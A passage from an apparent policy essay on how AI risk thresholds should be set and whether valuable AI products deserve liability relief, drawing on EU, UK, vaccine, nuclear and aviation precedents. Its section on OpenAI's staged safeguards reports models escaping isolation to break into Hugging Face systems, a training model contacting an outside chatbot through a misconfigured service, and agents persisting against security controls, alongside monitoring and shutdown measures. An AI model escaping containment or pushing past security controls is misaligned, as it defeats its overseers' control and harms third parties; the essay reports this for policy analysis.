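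The experiments are mixed as moral evidence. Punishing a company more because it placed a higher value on its customers' lives is hard to defend, so at least that part of the reaction looks like a mistake. The anger at deliberately weighing costs against lives is harder to dismiss. Jurors may be reacting to the company going ahead when it knew people would burn, which many moral theories treat as worse than not having thought about it. They may also share Keating's belief that money saved on each car is the wrong sort of thing to weigh against a death. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and a widespread reaction can still be wrong.

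They are better evidence about how companies will behave. An AI company that expects jurors to react this way has a reason not to write down how many people a filter would save and what it would cost. It may then make worse decisions about safety, and courts will find those decisions harder to check.

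## Set the safety threshold before release

A jury sees a company's risk calculations only after someone has been harmed, and for some harms that is too late. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, a verdict years later would save nobody, and no company could pay damages for a million deaths. A regulator, or a company's own safety lead, can decide before release how much risk is acceptable. A regulator can also order a company to write down its risk estimates, which companies that fear juries may be reluctant to do.

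Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether the product's social value should affect it. Under a fixed ceiling, a product whose risk is above the limit stays off the market however useful it is. American aviation has a limit of this kind, which is no higher for an airline with a popular route. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

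A regulator can instead weigh risk against benefit and allow any product that does more good than harm. Or it can combine the two approaches by rejecting any product whose risk is above a fixed ceiling, whatever its benefit, and weighing risk against benefit for the rest. Suppose the danger is a disaster that would kill 1,000 people, a loss of $5 billion if each death is valued at $5 million. Suppose also that the ceiling is a 1 in 1,000 chance of that disaster per year. The last three columns of the table show whether each product may be released.

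| Product | Yearly benefit | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm a year | Fixed ceiling | Weighing alone | Ceiling with weighing below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | $1 billion | 1 in 100 | $50 million | No | Yes | No |
| Novelty app | $2 million | 1 in 2,000 | $2.5 million | Yes | No | No |
| Everyday assistant | $1 billion | 1 in 2,000 | $2.5 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

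The fixed ceiling allows an app that does more harm than good. Weighing harms against benefits without a ceiling allows a model with an almost 10% chance of killing 1,000 people within a decade. The combined rule rejects both, and it can also require the assistant's maker to take further precautions.

### How the EU weighs medical devices

Under Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer must first reduce a device's risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, a more sensitive alarm on an insulin pump would catch more blocked tubes, but if it woke patients every night, many would switch it off, so the manufacturer need not make it that sensitive. The remaining risks must be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient".

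Clinical benefit is much narrower than social value. The regulation defines it as a positive effect on a person's health, shown by measurable outcomes that matter to patients, or a positive effect on patient management or public health. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence of the benefit, which an outside body examines for riskier devices. Jobs, exports and the company's future research don't count. The patient who benefits is usually also the person at risk, which avoids much of the unfairness of a chatbot endangering strangers.

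The regulation also covers some products with no medical purpose, such as colored contact lenses and wrinkle fillers. Since they have no clinical benefit to weigh, they must present either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection. So European lawmakers weigh risk against benefit when they recognize the kind of benefit, and otherwise set something close to a fixed limit on risk. An AI regulator could do the same by weighing the benefits of a tool that reads scans but not the benefits of an app used for fun. A general-purpose model can be used for both, so the regulator would have to apply the distinction to uses or features, as courts have done.

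### The British limits on tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses the combined rule. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the rule to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations that divided risks into three regions. HSE extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For large accidents, the UK's Health and Safety Executive separately treats a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of killing 50 or more people at once as intolerable.

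The test for the middle region comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed underground. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's ruling that a mine owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion" between them, with the burden far greater than the risk. This is stricter than the Hand formula, under which a company may omit a precaution whose burden is even slightly greater than the harm it prevents.

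How much higher is a matter of judgment. HSE has no formula, but at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station it suggested that the cost might have to be about twice the benefit for low risks to the public and about 10 times the benefit for high ones. If the factor were 2, a company would have to pay up to $80 million to prevent $40 million of harm, including for the $60 million filter that the Hand formula doesn't require.

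The region depends on whose risk the regulator looks at. In HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, inspectors consider hypothetical people at greatest risk, including people outside the site. For a chatbot, those might be the 150,000 users in crisis who each face a yearly risk of 1 in 18,750. That is within the middle region, so the company has to look for further precautions, although the average over 100 million users, 1 in 12.5 million, would be broadly acceptable. (If a precaution moves risk onto other people, HSE subtracts the added risk from the benefit, as a court should.)

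The Court of Appeal mentioned only money, time and trouble as the burdens of a safety measure, so an AI regulator that borrowed its test would also have to count the answers users lose. But if the regulator multiplied the harm by 10 before comparing it with honest users' losses, it could deprive them of a lot of useful service to prevent a small amount of harm. Multiplying by 10 is easier to defend when the safety measure mostly costs the company money.

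### Count the benefit when setting the limit

British officials did take social value into account. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* acknowledges that people must balance safety "against the benefits that we would otherwise forego". HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to risks imposed on the public in the wider interest of society, and without that interest there would be little reason to tolerate such a high risk. A chemical plant operator who asked for a higher limit because the plant is valuable to society would be counting the same benefit twice.

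Guidance often states that benefits don't matter above the unacceptable limit. In a footnote, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI interpret this as a rule for applying the threshold. They think benefits should always count when defining it. A regulator could therefore allow more risk for a class of AI systems with larger benefits, but it would set that limit before any company asks to release a particular system.

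A company that has spent a year and a great deal of money on a model will find it easy to believe that whatever risk it has measured is acceptable. Setting the threshold beforehand leaves less room for this motivated reasoning, but it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk, as Koessler and colleagues concede. They suggest that companies ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no single person can steer the overall risk estimate.

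It is hard to know where to set the limit. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the industries and countries in one survey accept yearly probabilities from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. Extending this rule to a million deaths would set the limit at one in a million billion a year. Nobody could show that an AI model meets that limit, so adopting it would amount to a ban.

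Deciding how far benefits should raise the limit is as hard for a regulator as for a court, though a regulator has longer to consider it. Maritime regulators used aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue can leave out benefits such as scientific advances.

They conclude that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, and to use risk thresholds to help set them. But they also allow a company to keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the capability "present[s] substantial benefits". The company would then be weighing benefits after seeing a bad risk estimate, which is when motivated reasoning is strongest. Their argument about timing suggests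 that somebody outside the company should have to approve such an exception.

### What the AI laws leave open

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in courts and schools, to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation has almost the same wording but, unlike Article 9, also requires weighing the risk against the benefit to the patient.

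The EU AI Act seems to count benefits when officials draw up the categories of high-risk uses or grant an emergency exception, but not when a company judges its own system. Article 7 requires the European Commission to consider a system's benefits to individuals and society when it changes the list of high-risk uses. Article 46 lets authorities temporarily allow a system onto the market before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. A company could argue that any judgment about acceptable risk depends on the benefit, but that reading seems less natural because lawmakers mentioned benefits explicitly in these other provisions. No court has yet had to decide the question, and the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati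 and Kolt, 2026).

General-purpose models have separate rules. The makers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how. Companies that accept its safety and security chapter agree to define tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable after allowing a margin of safety. The chapter has no step for weighing benefits against risks. But each company writes and applies its own criteria, subject to review by the EU's AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

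California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that an AI model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) limits how likely an accident that kills 50 people may be. California lets developers set that limit themselves and decide whether to count benefits.

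The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts applying that standard would probably have considered the model's social value, because American courts decide whether a risk is unreasonable partly by looking at the utility of the conduct. Later amendments removed the ban. The RAISE Act that takes effect on January 1, 2027 relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, as California's law does.

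So the American laws can hold a company to its own threshold but don't set one. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties and keeps its older framework for the risks it considers most serious. OpenAI warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so a regulator who wants to know what risk the company considers acceptable has to read both.

### What the companies have promised

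METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that the leading companies' policies share, including conditions for halting development, and notes that each policy takes its own approach. None of the four largest American developers has published a formula for weighing lives against benefits. They differ more in how much a rival's conduct can change their own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before OpenAI deploys a model with a "High" capability, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capability, the dangers, the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create. The list does not include benefits. But the group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders can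 reject them and are free to consider benefits.

A separate clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

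In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise not to train or deploy models beyond certain capabilities until it had the required safeguards. According to TIME, the new policy commits it to delaying development if its leaders think both that Anthropic leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The commitment doesn't apply if a rival is ahead, however large the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes since the previous report, which concern two capability thresholds and how the company prepares, redacts and reviews the reports.

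Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions have much less social value unless other developers take them too, and that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether they do. Applying the idea of social value to precautions in this way is more useful than applying it to models. Under Meta's framework, published the same month, the company would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe it can't otherwise prevent. This threshold also depends on rivals, because a model doesn't uniquely enable an attack if another model offers the same help. Meta stressed AI's benefits to society when it published the framework, but the framework's thresholds measure only danger.

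Companies revise these documents often, sometimes when a model is about to reach a limit. In 2025 OpenAI committed to halting development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards, and said it expected to update the framework before then. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. The new rules may well be better, but a limit that a company rewrites as its model approaches it gives less protection against motivated reasoning than one the company can't change alone.

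### When a rival is careless

These clauses have a sound argument behind them, since a filter on one model achieves little if attackers can use an equally capable unfiltered model.

This reasoning causes problems when everyone uses it. Suppose two companies have models that could help with a deadly attack. The yearly chance of an attack is close to zero if both have safeguards and 2% if one drops them. If both drop them, it rises only to 2.2%, because most attackers need only one model. Once the first company has dropped its safeguards, the second can truthfully say that dropping its own adds only 0.2 percentage points. The first can then say that restoring its safeguards would reduce the risk by only 0.2 points. Each can claim responsibility for less than a tenth of the 2.2% risk they created together.

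Koessler and colleagues had warned that each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's condition that it must remain safer than the careless rival helps only a little. If every company adopted it, the rest would need to be only slightly safer than the least careful one.

A fixed baseline would be a stronger protection, and OpenAI already uses one elsewhere in its framework. To decide whether a model has High capability in biology, OpenAI compares the help the model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, so the test doesn't become more lenient each time someone releases a new model. A regulator could also use a fixed date to set the ceiling, and consider rivals' current models only when deciding which precautions are worth taking below it.

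AI companies have recently moved toward supporting common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's view that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI wants all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time models pass an agreed threshold, but it has not proposed the exact threshold or explained how developers would show this. If such a rule applied to everyone, developers could report a careless rival for breaking it instead of becoming careless themselves to compete.

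Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks is "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right that a simple comparison treats the risk as fixed. The European rule for medical devices deals with this by requiring manufacturers to reduce the risk before they weigh what is left against the benefits. Somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

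### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, moves part of that decision earlier. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model passes from research to use by OpenAI's staff and then to the public. Before each step, the company reviews the model and its safeguards. It may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

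During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model behave. It trains its most advanced models without internet access, and a central system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI considers a model much more dangerous once staff begin using it, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

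A threshold that applied only at public release would not have covered the incident that led to these changes. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so OpenAI could hardly have cited the benefit to customers as a reason for exposing Hugging Face to the risk.

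Constantin estimates the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In September, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. These figures show how well the precautions work and how much computing and time they take, but not what chance of another escape OpenAI would accept.

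Benefits affect who gets a model. OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to vetted security workers through its Daybreak program and to vetted life scientists through its Rosalind program. Benefits can also affect when a model comes out. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Persistence can both help and harm, because an agent that keeps trying to finish a customer's task may also keep trying when a security control blocks it.

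Companies can reach different decisions about similar dangers. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Either company could be right about its own models, but an outsider would need access to both companies' models to check.

### Who should estimate the benefit

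These companies all earn money from releasing models, so their estimates of the models' value are suspect even if everyone involved is honest. In a report on its own public benefit, Anthropic (2026) describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office now prepares its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. Anthropic also cites more than 33,000 serious security flaws that people found with Claude. Some of the examples are clearly valuable, but the company chose them, and the 33,000 figure counts flaws whether or not they were repaired.

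Such a report also doesn't show what delaying a release would cost. Suppose a company values its new model at $12 billion a year, and a regulator wants three more months of testing. The model's value over those months is $3 billion, but if the previous model already provides 80% of that, the delay costs $600 million. To check the 80% figure, which matters most and is the easiest to understate, an outside assessor would need the company's data on how people use both models.

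Competition makes it more likely that some company will release a harmful capability by honest mistake. Suppose five companies could each release a capability that would leave society worse off, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the benefits outweigh the harms. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse. It is a reason to require companies to get a second opinion before release, even when nobody suspects them of bad faith.

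OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently examine the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. This is a serious attempt at an outside check on risk, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's claims about benefit. Under the 2025 framework, outside opinions were optional and the company's leaders made the final decision.

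SB 53 has a similar gap. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but has no matching rule for statements about benefits. General advertising rules may cover some of these, but a regulator who considers benefits in a release decision should ask for more evidence than an advertisement requires. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain kinds of advanced training. A company that wants credit for a benefit could submit a similar document stating who gains, how much they would lose from the precaution or delay, and what evidence would prove the estimate wrong.

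A regulator could keep a company's estimate of a model's benefit and compare it with the actual benefit a year later. If the company's last three models brought half the benefit it had predicted, the regulator would have a reason to halve the next prediction.

Outside checks can fail too, particularly when the company pays for them. The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German certification body it had hired approved its quality system. The fraud came to light in 2010. The Medical Device Regulation now requires certification bodies to inspect manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. The equivalent for AI would be an assessor who can test the model customers actually use, on a day the company didn't choose, and publish the result without its permission. The assessor also needs to report to someone who can stop a release, because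 a company that has announced its launch date may not want to listen.

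## Choose the form of relief if the benefit deserves support

A product can meet its safety threshold and still injure some people. A maker that had to pay for all those injuries might withdraw a product that does more good than harm. This is the best economic argument for giving a valuable AI product legal relief, but it supports some kinds of relief much better than others.

### When a maker leaves a worthwhile market

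Strict liability affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Steven Shavell set out the argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A driver who has to pay for every accident she causes will take only the trips worth their full cost.

This assumes that the person who creates the risk also gets the benefit. Keith Hylton dropped that assumption in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008). He argued that strict liability suits activities whose risks to others greatly exceed their benefits to others, and that negligence works better when the two are closer. The law makes people pay for the harm they cause but rarely lets them charge for benefits that nobody asked for. Ariel Porat argued in *Private Production of Public Goods* (2009) that it should let them charge more often. An AI company could hardly use such a right, because it would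 have to find and bill every patient whose doctor made a better diagnosis with its model.

Suppose customers pay 100 a year for a product, which is what it is worth to them, and other people gain 50 from it without paying. With every reasonable precaution, the product costs 90 to supply and still causes harm of 30. Society gains 100 + 50 − 90 − 30 = 30. Under strict liability the maker loses 20 and leaves the market, so society loses the 30. Under negligence the maker owes nothing for the harm, so it earns 10 and stays. A public grant of slightly more than 20 would also keep it in business under strict liability, and the victims would receive full compensation.

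Now suppose one of the maker's precautions costs 10 and prevents harm of 25. Without it, the product costs 80 and causes harm of 55. A maker with no liability would drop the precaution, because its profit would rise from 10 to 20, but society's gain would fall from 30 to 15. Other people get their benefit of 50 either way. So the external benefit is a reason to help the maker with the harm of 30 that remains after the precaution, but not to let it take less care.

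Before giving any help, a legislator should ask whether customers would pay more. If they would pay 120, the maker could raise its price and stay in business under strict liability without help. An AI company can charge its users or show them advertisements, but it can't charge people who benefit without using the product. The benefit to hundreds of millions of satisfied users is therefore weaker evidence for relief than a smaller benefit to people who never use the product.

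Negligence also gives the wrong amount of relief, because it relieves the maker of the residual harm regardless of the size of the external benefit. If other people gained only 10 from the product, society would be 10 worse off each year, but the maker would still earn 10 and stay in the market. The more dangerous of two products with the same external benefit would also get more relief.

### Who pays, and what happens to the precaution

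The table applies six rules to the same product. The maker chooses whichever option earns more, or leaves if both would lose money.

| Rule | Profit with the precaution | Profit without it | What the maker does | Who pays for the harm | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | −20 | −35 | Leaves | Nobody, as there is none | 0 |
| Negligence | 10 | −35 | Stays, takes the precaution | Victims 30 | 30 |
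| Strict liability capped at 10 | 0 | 10 | Stays, drops the precaution | Maker 10, victims 45 | 15 |
| Full immunity | 10 | 20 | Stays, drops the precaution | Victims 55 | 15 |
| Immunity only with the precaution | 10 | −35 | Stays, takes the precaution | Victims 30 | 30 |
| Strict liability and a grant of 20 | 0 | −15 | Stays, takes the precaution | Maker 10, taxpayers 20 | 30 |

The cap fails because the maker pays 10 whether it causes harm of 30 or 55. No other cap would work here. The maker can afford to stay in the market and take the precaution only if the cap is 10 or less, but it then earns more without the precaution. A cap weakens the incentive to take care less under negligence, because a careful maker owes nothing. A careless maker earns 20 minus the cap, so the precaution is still worthwhile if the cap is above 10.

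Negligence, conditional immunity and the grant all leave society 30 better off, but only the grant compensates the victims. The public receives the external benefit of 50, so it seems fairer for taxpayers to contribute 20 than for a few injured people to lose 30. Fletcher's view supports the same conclusion, since he would let a useful activity continue but require those who run it to compensate the people it endangers.

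Grants also have drawbacks. The taxes that fund them discourage some useful work, and officials have to estimate the external benefit, which companies have an incentive to exaggerate. A government could avoid part of this problem by paying for results, such as a fixed sum for each serious software flaw that an AI system finds and a maintainer repairs. Legislators may still prefer liability shields because their cost never appears in a budget, but this is a reason to be suspicious of shields, since someone still has to pay that cost.

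### Vaccines: a shield, a fund and a regulator

The US vaccine scheme is the best precedent for relief based on external benefits, because vaccinating a child also protects the people around her. By the mid-1980s, parents were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three American makers had left the market. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

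Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A compensation fund draws on a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. An injured person must file a claim with the government before suing the manufacturer, and doesn't have to prove anyone was at fault. An official table lists injuries and the time within which each must appear, and the law presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that appears within that time. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. It has paid more than $5 billion since 1988.

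The Act also protects makers from liability for unavoidable side effects if they prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled six to two that the Act bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Hannah Bruesewitz had begun having seizures after a vaccination at six months old. After the special court rejected her claim, her parents sued Wyeth, arguing that the company could have sold a safer vaccine. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling left nobody with a legal duty to make sure that vaccine makers improve their designs as science advances. The majority relied on federal health agencies to do that work.

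So the scheme removed one source of pressure on vaccine design but kept another, because the FDA still decides which vaccines companies may sell. The tax doesn't reward a maker for a safer product, since it depends on how many diseases a vaccine prevents, not how many injuries it causes. An AI company that asks for the same liability shield without a comparable regulator or fund is asking for more than Congress gave vaccine makers.

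The table of injuries would also be hard to copy. Doctors know roughly which injuries a vaccine can cause and how soon they appear. Nobody could write a similar list for a chatbot, which might be involved in a suicide, a fraud or a false accusation months after the conversation. A list might work for a narrower product, such as a tool that reads scans, where the likely injury is harm from a missed tumor.

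Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers vaccine and nuclear schemes as models for compensating people harmed by AI across borders. Tran argues that vaccination and renewable energy clearly produce public goods, and that it is harder to justify using public money to insure private technology that doesn't. Some uses of general-purpose AI, such as finding flaws in software that everyone uses, look like public goods, but others, such as writing advertisements, do not.

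### Nuclear power: a high cap and a shared bill

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The operator of each site now buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. That makes roughly $16 billion available, and the companies' liability stops there. After a serious accident, operators also give up their main legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Congress extended the Act in 2024 for another forty years.

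The cap is a subsidy of unknown size. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) put it at about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules of the late 1980s, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Economists struggle to agree because the cap matters only in a nuclear accident larger than any the country has had. Claims from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 came to roughly $71 million, including legal costs. The subsidy from a cap on liability for AI catastrophes would be at least as hard to estimate.

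The shared bill is the more useful idea for AI, because it gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. Fear of regulators and of losing public support probably mattered too. Under their present policies, the few companies that build the most powerful AI models can skip some precautions if a rival is careless. If they had to pay for one another's disasters, the rival's carelessness would cost them money.

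The comparison with nuclear power is limited because investigators would know which reactor had leaked, but they may not know which company's model helped an attacker. Nuclear operators also need a federal license before they can run a reactor.

### Section 230: immunity without conditions

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, gives websites nearly full immunity for what their users post, and sites don't have to take any particular precaution to keep it. Many people credit the statute with the growth of the American internet, but its effect is hard to measure because it applied to the whole country at once and left no comparison group.

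A more informative case came in March 2018, when Congress removed part of the immunity by passing a law known as FOSTA, which exposed websites to more liability for sex trafficking. Within days, Craigslist closed its personal ads, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most people who used those ads were doing nothing illegal. Craigslist had let them post for free, so it lost little by closing the section, while its users lost a good deal. One closure is only an anecdote, but it fits the economic argument well and shows that liability can end a lawful service whose owner captures little of its value.

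Section 230 probably won't give AI companies the same protection. It covers information from somebody else, and a company responsible even "in part" for creating the information falls outside it. A chatbot composes its own answers. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the statute might not protect such material. An AI company that wants this kind of immunity will therefore probably need a new law.

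### Measured effects in small aircraft and medical implants

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1993. They blamed lawsuits, many over decades-old planes. In 1994 Congress barred most product liability suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used this age limit in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) to study what happens when liability ends.

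The end of aircraft manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. Owners retired some old planes and flew less at night, and pilots filed flight plans and wore seat belts more often. They probably took more care because they had more to lose from a crash once they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

This is good evidence that shielding a maker from liability can make users more careful, but only when users can prevent the accident. A doctor can check an AI system's diagnosis, but a man shot by a chatbot user has no similar way to prevent the harm. The study also did not test whether a shield makes makers careless, because they had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and remained liable for new ones. An AI company can change its product every week, so shielding the current version would immediately weaken the company's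 reasons to be careful.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found evidence for the opposite concern, that liability can discourage innovation, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). In the 1980s, Vitek sold jaw implants that each contained a few cents' worth of Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won, but its defense cost tens of millions of dollars. It and other suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants. Patenting of implants fell by about 36% compared with other medical devices. Congress limited the liability of suppliers of such materials in 1998.

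DuPont's position resembled that of a company that sells access to a language model for a fraction of a cent per request and is then sued over somebody else's medical app. Both would give up little revenue by refusing to supply a risky market, while patients could lose a useful product. So there is some evidence for Goldman's worry about suppliers of AI models. The worry is much weaker for a company that sells its own chatbot to the public, because that company collects the subscription and controls the design. Protecting suppliers can also leave victims with nobody to sue when the company that sold the final product is bankrupt. A legislator who shields model suppliers could deal with this by requiring app makers to carry insurance. Tran reports that large insurers are already piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors.

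Less liability doesn't always mean more innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that there was less patenting of medical devices in American states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. One plausible reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that make mistakes less likely. Among American manufacturers, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that moderate liability costs were associated with more research and new products, while very high costs were associated with less of both. Patents are an imperfect measure, since some of the implants that were never patented might have been as bad as Vitek's. An AI company that says liability will stop innovation should show that its own liability costs are in the very high range.

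### A compensation fund for AI

A fund can pay victims even when no court would hold the company liable. Erdélyi and Erdélyi based their AI guarantee schemes on the funds that protect bank depositors. Companies in each sector would have to join, because a voluntary fund tends to attract the riskiest members. All companies would pay in advance, and riskier ones would pay more. An injured person would file a claim without a trial and, if they accepted an award, give up the right to sue.

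They recognize that the main weakness of such funds is that no-fault compensation can encourage carelessness. Suppose ten makers like the one in the table share the cost of all their victims equally. If one drops the precaution, it saves 10 and causes an extra 25 of harm, but its contribution rises by only 2.5. If all ten drop it, each saves 10 but pays 25 more. Contributions that depend on risk solve this, because a maker that dropped the precaution would pay the whole 25 itself.

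But these schemes would mainly cover harm that nobody could foresee, which makes it difficult to set those contributions in advance. Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggest basing them partly on estimates of what victims could win in court, but that works poorly when victims would win nothing. A fund could instead give a discount for precautions that experts think reduce many kinds of harm, such as monitoring and outside testing, and adjust each company's contribution after its first accidents. It could also collect some of the money after harm occurs, as the nuclear scheme does, though Erdélyi and Erdélyi reject this because companies would have to pay when they are already in trouble.

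Tracy Pearl, an American law professor, has proposed a compensation scheme for people injured by self-driving cars. Buyers and sellers would both pay a tax on each car, because both benefit from it. Manufacturers could join only if they shared data and took part in a program to improve their designs. This is a sensible bargain because manufacturers would have to help prevent future accidents in exchange for relief from lawsuits.

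A fund that only the industry pays for would not keep the maker in the table in business, because the maker would contribute 30, the same as its bill under strict liability. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's scheme would compensate victims and give companies more certainty, but it would not support external benefits unless the public also contributed. They ask courts to provide that support by adding the product's utility to the Hand formula, which would reduce precautions instead of costs.

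### The RISE Act's shield for professional tools

Senator Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The bill would protect an AI developer from lawsuits over errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the developer's product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the main instructions that shape the system's behavior and a model card describing its training data, performance and limits. It would also have to tell professionals how the product is known to fail, and update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

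The bill opens with a finding that unclear liability holds back "beneficial technologies". Yet its conditions concern disclosure, and none requires the developer to make the product safer. The bill defines an error partly as a false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so it would excuse much ordinary negligence as well as accidents nobody could have prevented.

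Suppose a developer learns that its scan-reading tool misses a certain kind of tumor. A repair would cost $1 million and allow the tool to catch twenty more tumors a year. The developer describes the fault in its documents within 30 days but doesn't repair it. It keeps its immunity unless a court considers that decision reckless. A patient whose tumor was missed can sue the doctor, but a doctor who used the tool reasonably owes nothing, so the patient may bear the whole loss.

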